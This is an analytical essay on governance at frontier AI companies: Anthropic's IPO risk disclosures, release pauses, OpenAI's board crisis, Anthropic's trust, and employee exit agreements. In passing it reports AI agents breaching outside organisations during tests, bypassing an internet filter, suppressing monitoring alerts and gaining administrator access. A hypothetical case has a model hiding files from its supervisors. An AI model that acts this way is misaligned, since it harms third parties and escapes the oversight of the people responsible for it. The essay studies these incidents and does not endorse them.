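A company preparing to go public has a legal reason to disclose its risks, since investors can sue if it hides them. Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages are about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX's earlier filing had 38 pages on risks.

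Some of these warnings concern release decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and may fail to spot abilities that it should restrict. Anthropic added that other companies may not adopt similar safeguards. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports a warning that the models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

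In its draft IPO filing, which Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic also gave a commercial reason for releasing often, explaining that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). An employee who asks for a month's delay is therefore asking the company to depart from its business plan.

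Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion on computing power, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's report on its amended filing of 2 November. The September draft gave a total of about $518 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one deal, with SpaceX's AI business, a direct competitor, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

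Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, so its commitments for the next year would use up roughly all of its revenue at that rate. If it held back its next model for three months, it would still owe suppliers about $17 billion for that period. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances, because its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its costs are fixed.

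Still, Anthropic could survive a long delay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the listing, which together would cover a year of these commitments three times. Investors cannot force a release either, since the founders hold most of the general vote. The pressure comes from bills due over the next few years and from a share price based on expectations of very fast growth.

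In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing counts harm to other people only as a possible cost to Anthropic, as securities rules allow. He also quotes its warning that the company's public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If lawyers at AI companies take this warning seriously, they may advise staff to write less down.

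OpenAI has published no comparable document, because its June filing is confidential. The company decided not to list in 2026, and Altman gave safety as the reason. That decision reduces some of the pressure from the stock market, but it also means OpenAI does not have to publish its own list of risks.

### Delays that cost money

The companies also made several decisions in 2026 that are hard to explain by competition alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, as it announced on 18 August. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

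On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. A month later, it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself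 only to the evaluators. Mowshowitz likewise reads the listing document to mean that Anthropic would not do the rest alone.

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay, and AI shares fell sharply. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Reuters saw as a response to the success of GPT-6 Astra. The company said its call for a slower pace was mostly about future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That position is consistent but also convenient, because it lets the company keep selling its current products and puts off the sacrifice.

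By 25 September OpenAI had also paused training and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) attributes this to poor results in safety evaluations.

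OpenAI's decision to shelve its AI model is the best evidence against a simple reading of the race model. The company's own tests found the problem, and it held the AI model back less than a week after Anthropic had released a strong competitor. This would be consistent with the race model if OpenAI felt comfortably ahead, but the company gave up at least some of whatever lead it had.

Even so, nearly all of these decisions came after an incident that publicly embarrassed the company. By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, California's attorney general was formally investigating it, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. After a company's agents have hacked a stranger's servers, another incident would drive away customers and bring lawsuits, so a pause may simply be good business. Companies can evidently stop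 when they have to, but these pauses are not evidence that they would have stopped without the publicity.

Anthropic can point to a few decisions without such an obvious trigger. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Amodei later delayed the training of Anthropic's next leading model by at least six weeks, which is more than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing but a small part of the year or two that the September essay called for.

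If companies slow down mainly after accidents, safety depends on small accidents happening before large ones. This worked in 2026, when agents broke into computer systems with no reported deaths. A first accident could be much worse, and in that case only insiders who had seen the warning signs could raise the alarm in time.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He argues that the company created a public nuisance (a danger to the public at large) and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. The defendants are OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

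Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In his statement, quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents and blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

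According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, Bonta's complaint also alleges that OpenAI afterwards kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security could not contain them, and that some agents gained administrator-level access to the company's critical systems. He cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. He also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and "self-serving blog posts".

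OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

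OpenAI is right that its rivals have had similar incidents, since Anthropic disclosed its own in July. But if every company has the same problem, that also fits the race model, in which each has the same reason to hurry. It could equally mean that agents are very hard to contain, however much time a company takes. Internal records could help separate these explanations, for example by showing whether anyone at OpenAI asked for a more secure test environment and what the answer was. If the case gets far enough that each side must hand over documents, the public may learn more about this than it has from the company's reports.

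Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. In the race model, a team cuts corners because winning brings a reward, so a company that expected to lose the profits from a rushed release would have less reason to rush. The threat will be weak, however, if a judgment comes years after the release or if companies outside California face nothing similar.

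### Whether revenue pays for safety

Anthropic and OpenAI respond that commercial success makes AI safer, because safety research needs skilled staff and a great deal of computing power, and a company must have the most dangerous models to study them. On listing day, Hindustan Times reports, Amodei argued that Anthropic's stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Calvin's list of complaints includes a blunter remark by Anthropic: "you can't do safety from second place."

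The race model cannot fully test this argument because it assumes that all teams are equally inclined to be careful. If one company is more careful than the others, the world is safer when it wins. But any company can claim to be more careful, and several do. A company that believes this about itself will find it easier to excuse a rushed release, because the alternative seems to be a win for a less careful company.

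Anthropic also told investors that the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI. Some customers surely care about this. A bank, for example, does not want an agent that opens files without permission. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that winning large corporate clients means helping them build confidence in the technology.

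But customers mostly reward what they can see, and they have no way of noticing that a company skipped a test for a danger that would fall on strangers. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's growth in the third quarter as disappointing, and attributes it partly to users disliking several of its models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still rose by 47% in three months, so the reaction to quality was mild, but it came quickly.

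The money does not automatically go to safety either. Anthropic told investors in a filing that safety work is "resource-intensive", has unclear returns, and competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. Wang and Soni report that the filing did not disclose how much the company spends on safety. The nearest public figure is that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. One week's figure cannot show whether that share has risen as the company has grown richer.

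## What boards, trusts and safety committees can stop

If a tester cannot persuade her managers to delay a release, the last resort in most companies is the board of directors, which shareholders elect and which can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders who want a quick release will tend to elect directors who agree with them, so OpenAI and Anthropic gave part of the power to choose directors to people with no shares in the business. These people can do little for the tester unless they hear about the problem and can keep their posts after acting on it.

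### The week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board was very independent on paper. It ran a non-profit that controlled the business. Its six directors chose their own successors, nobody else could remove them, and they had no duty to make money for investors. The three outside directors held no shares in the company. Microsoft, which had invested billions, had no seat.

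On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the staff almost no further explanation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity (TIME, *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*). Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the outside directors who had voted against him, left the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also lost his seat. He had voted to dismiss Altman but later signed the staff letter.

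The staff had money at stake that week because the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Signing the letter also carried little risk, because the company could hardly retaliate against nine-tenths of its workforce. Equity can therefore encourage employees to act together to protect the share price, even though it makes them cautious about objecting alone.

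Money was probably not the only reason employees backed Altman. Many admired him, and the directors had given them no good reason to think he deserved to go. The crisis is also an imperfect test of a safety veto. After a review by the law firm WilmerHale, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner disagrees in part, saying that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't settle the point.

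The directors had full legal authority throughout, but they lost because the staff could all move to Microsoft, which would have left the non-profit in control of a company with almost no employees.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise its charitable assets. Before allowing the October 2025 restructuring, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California negotiated conditions on how the OpenAI Foundation would use its control of the business.

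The most important rule requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the Group's. He may attend all the Group's board and committee meetings and must receive its safety information. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

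This is a stronger formal veto than anything the board had used before 2023, because the committee can stop one release without having to dismiss anyone. But its members are not well separated from the business. When the restructuring closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on the Group's board. The Foundation's board can replace the committee's members, and the Foundation owns a large stake in the company whose releases the committee might halt. The committee also depends on what staff tell it, and Kolter's right to attend meetings will not help if managers settle a disputed test result beforehand.

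Fried, a scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026), doubts that the conditions will last. He expects OpenAI to go back to the attorneys general and ask for changes if investors dislike the structure, and he says Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants." The attorneys general could refuse, and Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack suggests that he, at least, is willing to confront the company.

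Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, sued in 2024 to change who controlled it, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had donated. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, and it went ahead seven months later. The litigation has not restored OpenAI's old form or taken control from the Foundation, which was still in charge when Bonta sued both it and the business in November 2026.

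### Anthropic's trust and its founders

During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not, according to TIME. Anthropic had an ordinary board with duties to shareholders and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that chose some of the directors. A spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). This limit makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but trustees who object to a release must act through others.

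Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors. It is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first the trust could elect one of the company's five directors, and the proportion it could elect grew with time and fundraising. The trustees gain nothing when the company does well, because the trust's single Class T share pays no money and they cannot sell it.

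Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the trust elects four of the board's seven directors, but it does not fully control the fourth seat. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of a CTV News report, gives the details. The trust elects three directors on its own. The other shareholders elect three more, and in practice the founders decide these seats because they hold 50.1% of that vote. The trust nominates the remaining director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the agreement of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

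Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board seats. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help block the trust's choice of the seventh director.

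The seven founders vote through a company called Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote and the majority decides, so four founders can control its vote. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, by a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their holdings are almost equal, so four founders who own about 6% can outvote all the other shareholders. This arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for new shareholders to take over quickly.

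It is less clear who can change the trust itself. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies, warned in 2024 that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's pre-listing charter and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Any such power would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

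Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' special shares carry a vote on only a few matters, and the trust is probably one of them. Before deciding how forcefully to act, a trustee would need to know how large a majority of employees the founders need.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Who can remove its members or change its powers | What it gains from the company's success |
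|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | Its own directors | Any decision of the business, by replacing the Group's directors | Its own directors; the attorneys general must have notice of major changes | The Foundation holds shares and a warrant for more |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation board | The release of a model | The Foundation board | Nothing directly, but it belongs to the Foundation |
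| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Nothing directly; it elects three directors and nominates a fourth | Its own trustees; apparently the founders and employees acting together | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Founder LLC | The seven co-founders are its members | Shareholder proposals, and the trust's choice of seventh director through the nominating committee | Nobody outside it while at least three founders remain | The members' own shares, worth nearly $150 billion at listing |

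### A dispute over a release date

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on 1 March. In February its testers find that the model sometimes hides files from the people supervising it, and ask for three more months. All seven founders would rather release on time with extra monitoring, but all five trustees would rather wait.

The trustees can't intervene until they learn of a problem. They have a right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. But a company that releases models every few months may not bring each release to the board. If this one never reaches the board, the trustees may learn about the hidden files only from an employee or a director they have elected. Two of those directors, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell,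 make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they are the most likely to hear about the files.

The trustees then ask the board to delay. The directors they elected do not have to obey, since they owe the same duties as the other directors. The trustees could replace a director who refused, but they would need a willing successor before 1 March. If all three of the trust's directors vote to delay and the three whom the founders elected vote to release, the seventh director decides.

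If the seventh director votes to release, the founders win four to three. The trustees can try to replace that director, but the nominating committee has to agree, and Daniela Amodei sits on it. The trustees have no other vote, so the model is released on 1 March.

If the seventh director votes to delay, the trustees win by the same margin. The board can order Dario Amodei to wait and can dismiss him if he refuses. The founders' 50.1% does not help them, because it does not count in elections for the trust's seats. They cannot remove the seventh director on their own, because the rule that protected them in the previous case now protects that director.

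The founders could then ask the staff to vote with them to overrule the trust. An employee with 20,000 shares who thought the delay would cut the share price by 5% would expect to lose $83,000 at the listing price. She might still support the trustees, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and investors do not always dislike a delay. But the vote would put the decision to thousands of people who profit from releases, which the trust was supposed to prevent. The founders could also threaten to leave. The trustees would then face a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023, and they would not gain control immediately even if the founders left.

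A vacant seat could change the result. According to loops, in early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was empty and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. If the tie-breaking rule still applied after the listing, an empty seventh seat would produce a three-three vote, and he would decide.

The listing strengthened one way the trustees can put pressure on the company. US securities rules require a listed company to report within four business days when a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, and to publish any letter the director writes about it. Three directors could resign together and tell every shareholder why. The founders would probably fear that more than losing a vote, but the directors can do it only once, and the trust would then have to find three replacements.

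### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have no body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk when it went public (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). An employee who takes a safety concern to the top of one of these companies will reach the founder or directors whom the founder can replace.

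DeepMind's founders tried to get more independence after Google bought the company in 2014. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a separate legal structure. Meta pays for an Oversight Board that can overturn its decisions about posts on its social networks, but the board has no say over the release of AI models. Google and Meta also have staff who review models for danger, but executives appoint these reviewers and can overrule them.

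Meta's experience with child safety shows how little other shareholders can do in such a company. Activist investors raised the subject at its annual meetings for years, but Meta resisted, and they never had the votes to make Zuckerberg act. They may have been right about the financial risk. After the harm had happened, lawsuits led Meta to agree in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the concerns, according to The Straits Times.

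A single controlling founder is not always worse for safety, because Musk or Zuckerberg could cancel a release in an afternoon without needing four votes out of seven. But if the founder does not want to cancel it, employees have nobody to appeal to.

### Who can enforce a public benefit duty

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Musk's takeover of Twitter, according to Head Topics. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and selling to him at a high price, and their duties to shareholders pointed towards selling. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have weighed other considerations. But this legal status does little to force directors to put safety first.

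Only shareholders can sue over the balancing itself, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI a 2% stake is worth billions, so probably only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few large investors could bring a case. In a listed company, shareholders need only 2% or $2 million of stock between them, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so two engineers with $1 million of shares each could together sue its directors for neglecting humanity's interests.

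They would probably lose, because a court accepts a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that a person of sound judgement could have approved. Under the statute, owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict, even for a founder who holds $20 billion in shares and votes for a profitable release. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance properly does not count as bad faith, which makes it easier for a company to shield its directors from paying damages.

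People outside the company have even less recourse. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue for the damage, but not over how the directors had balanced its interests. The corporation must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but Delaware does not require an independent check of the report. OpenAI's conditions are stricter on safety questions because they require the directors to ignore shareholders' returns, and because state officials who own no shares negotiated them.

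### The sceptics and the companies' defence

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. According to Head Topics, she also worries that Silicon Valley is an echo chamber whose leaders sincerely believe their work helps humanity, and so may never ask how to measure the benefit. This problem is harder to solve than greed, because a director who owns no shares could hold the same belief.

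Other critics doubt that the trust's choices will help much with AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that at least one director the trust appointed has shown no visible interest in extreme risks. These criticisms have some force, since Reed Hastings, the lead independent director and a former streaming executive, may not know which test results should alarm him. But a board of AI researchers might be worse at resisting a determined chief executive, and directors can ask experts for advice.

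Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik calls the founders' control nearly impregnable and asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer devoted to safety. The hypothetical dispute suggests that the outcome would depend mostly on the seventh director, whom the trustees can't choose without the nominating committee's consent.

Anthropic has conceded part of the legal criticism, acknowledging in its explanation of the trust that public benefit status allows directors to balance public interests against profit but does not make them directly accountable for doing so. It created the trust to fill that gap. Anthropic argues that the founders' votes protect its mission from investors, who could otherwise replace the directors after any expensive delay. It also gives its strategic business partners mostly non-voting shares, so the large companies that supply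 its money and chips cannot easily vote for a faster schedule.

That defence is convincing about outside investors but less so about the founders, who run the company and have more money in it than almost any investor. The Class F share protects them from shareholders who want to hurry, and would do the same if shareholders wanted them to slow down. Spreading the votes among seven people is still safer than giving them all to one, because Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him. But the seven left OpenAI together and have worked closely for years, so they may disagree less often than strangers would.

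Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that she could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening there too, but that she was proud of the companies for thinking about the risks at all. To avoid such a crisis, trustees would need to make sure staff understood their reasons before a confrontation, which OpenAI's directors never did. Trustees would also need staff to feel free to bring them evidence.

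## How exit agreements and confidentiality rules keep insiders quiet

An insider who wants to take evidence to a trustee, a regulator or a journalist first has to check what she has signed. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to give up either their equity or their freedom to criticise the company. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life, and that a former employee broke the agreement merely by admitting that it existed. Outsiders therefore did not know about these terms.

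### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The paperwork that employees signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity units, even the vested ones. A general release is usually a promise not to sue, so a new employee who noticed this requirement had little reason to worry about it.

When the employee resigned, she received a much longer contract under the same name. It included a promise not to sue, but also a non-disparagement clause, a confidentiality clause covering the contract itself, a ban on recruiting OpenAI's staff, and a duty to settle disputes in private arbitration. An employee who signed could not post that a model had launched too early, even if all her evidence had already appeared in a newspaper.

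In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer to departing employees expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to get legal advice, and a company representative refused. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

Departing staff in many industries sign non-disparagement clauses in return for severance pay. OpenAI offered its departing staff only the equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

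One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents in which it threatened to exclude him from future tender offers rather than cancel his units. He would have kept the units but might never have been able to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held the equity, which Altman signed in April 2023, gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

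### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast progress in AI. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" by spending more time and money on guarding against AI's risks. He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement.

Daniel Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. TIME's article *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. The figures differ partly because private units have no market price. In *simeon_c's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, simeon_c suggested that donors should make up some of the loss. Kokotajlo replied that he had given up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He did not yet know what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and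 media attention scared him a little, but he wanted to be able to criticise the company later.

Despite his refusal, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. He could tell the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI, but he could not publish its test results.

Readers of the thread disagreed about whether the sacrifice was worthwhile. One asked whether he would have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. Another answered that nobody under a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should lead an AI safety organisation, because their silence about the company would be hard to interpret. A reader of Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) doubted that even Kokotajlo had much to reveal that the world needed to know.

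That may be true of technical information, but Kokotajlo could describe the choice OpenAI had given him because he had not signed, and within weeks the company changed its terms for everyone else. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, credit the press coverage for the change and say the law offered him little protection. He kept his equity in the end, and in June 2024 he helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI company insiders asked for the freedom to speak about risks.

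### OpenAI's reversal

After Piper's first story appeared on 17 May, OpenAI told her it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Altman apologised the next day, saying he had not known about the provision and that it should never have been in the company's documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff it had been there since 2019.

On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. Kwon had signed a letter requiring a departing employee to sign within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the exit agreement. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew. But according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February, and Lightcap was still signing documents with the same threat on 29 April.

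OpenAI wrote to former staff on 23 May that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Senior people, who tend to know the most, are also the most likely to have negotiated one.

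Mowshowitz thought the letter might not bind OpenAI, because it was not a new contract. A court might well hold the company to a written promise that people had relied on, but a former employee would have to go to court to find out. The letter also left OpenAI in control of tender offers. In June 2024 CNBC reported that the company had promised to treat current and former employees alike in those sales.

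### How a clause works without a court

Altman's statement that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be true. If nearly everyone signs the exit agreement, the company has no need to carry out the threat.

Suppose a former employee has signed and is now thinking of speaking. Let c be the chance that the company tries to enforce the clause and w the chance that it wins. E is the equity she would lose, and L is what she would pay her lawyers. Her expected cost is

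c × (w × E + L)

If E is $1.7 million, L is $200,000, c is 50% and w is 20%, her expected cost is $270,000. If her lawyer is certain the clause is void, w falls to zero, but her expected cost is still $100,000. This is because each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, even when it wins. She may also be unable to sell her units while the dispute lasts. The same legal bill would hardly matter to a company worth about $80 billion at the time, and one lawsuit might keep hundreds of other people quiet.

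A lawyer could not have been certain whether such an exit agreement was enforceable. California restricts clauses that stop employees from discussing unlawful acts at work, but a reckless model release may be legal. The state also gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement, and a seven-day deadline roughly meets that minimum.

Vague wording also keeps insiders quiet. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter said he had met many people who felt constrained even by agreements with no non-disparagement clause. He said they shared almost nothing about the organisation because they were unsure what they could legally say.

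The ban on mentioning the agreement also kept departing employees from learning from one another. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI always extended the seven-day deadline when someone pushed back, but the next person to leave had no way of knowing that. Private arbitration has a similar effect, since one employee's win would not normally become public.

After the story broke, people on LessWrong proposed a "canary", a dated statement on a personal website that its owner has signed no agreement whose existence she must hide. If she later signs one, she takes the statement down, and readers can infer that she has signed. Some civil-rights groups favour a similar device for secret government orders. Outsiders could learn from a canary that a secret agreement exists, but not what the person would have said without it.

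### The case for confidentiality

Frontier AI companies have good reasons to keep many things secret. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product without paying to train it, and can then try to strip out its safeguards. A rival can save months if a former employee tells it which training methods failed.

Some information is dangerous to publish. If a red-teamer finds a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards and help with a cyberattack, and she publishes it before engineers fix the problem, criminals may be the first to use it. Reporting it to the company or a regulator could get the problem fixed without that risk.

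Confidentiality also protects customers' data, and engineers may discuss a bad test result more honestly if they don't expect the press to report what they say. Even people who worry about AI safety accept much of this confidentiality. One commenter in the thread had signed OpenAI confidentiality agreements about three times, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and considered them reasonable.

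These reasons do not justify a non-disparagement clause, because criticism based on public information reveals no weights, methods or security flaws. The best argument for such clauses is that they help settle disputes, with the employee accepting money in return for silence. A lawyer who writes employment contracts told Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect to sign one, but even he thought the seven-day deadline was unacceptable.

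### Where a clause becomes too broad

A narrow clause might forbid a departing engineer from revealing model weights, source code, training methods, customer data and unfixed security flaws. It would explicitly allow her to report anything in confidence to a government agency or her own lawyer, and to give her opinions in public. A broad clause might forbid her from revealing "any non-public information", saying anything that could harm the company's reputation, or mentioning the agreement.

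If the engineer knows that her team skipped two of ten planned safety tests to meet a launch date, what she can say about it depends on the wording of the clause.

| What she says, and to whom | Narrow clause | Broad clause |
|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence that gets round the model's safeguards, to the public | Breach | Breach |
| That the team skipped two tests, to a regulator | No breach | Breach |
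| That the team skipped two tests, to a journalist | No breach | Breach |
| Which two tests the team skipped, to a journalist | Unclear | Breach |
| That the company releases models too quickly, to the public | No breach | Breach |
| That she has signed an agreement limiting what she may say, to a friend | No breach | Breach |

The fourth row is hard because the names of the skipped tests could show attackers where to look. If the tests measured whether the model could help someone hack a power station, she should probably tell only the regulator. If they measured how often it gave wrong dates, publishing their names would do no harm. A clause that lists what is secret leaves a few difficult cases like this, but a ban on "any non-public information" also covers the number of tests, which is no use to an attacker.

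### Immunity under trade-secret law

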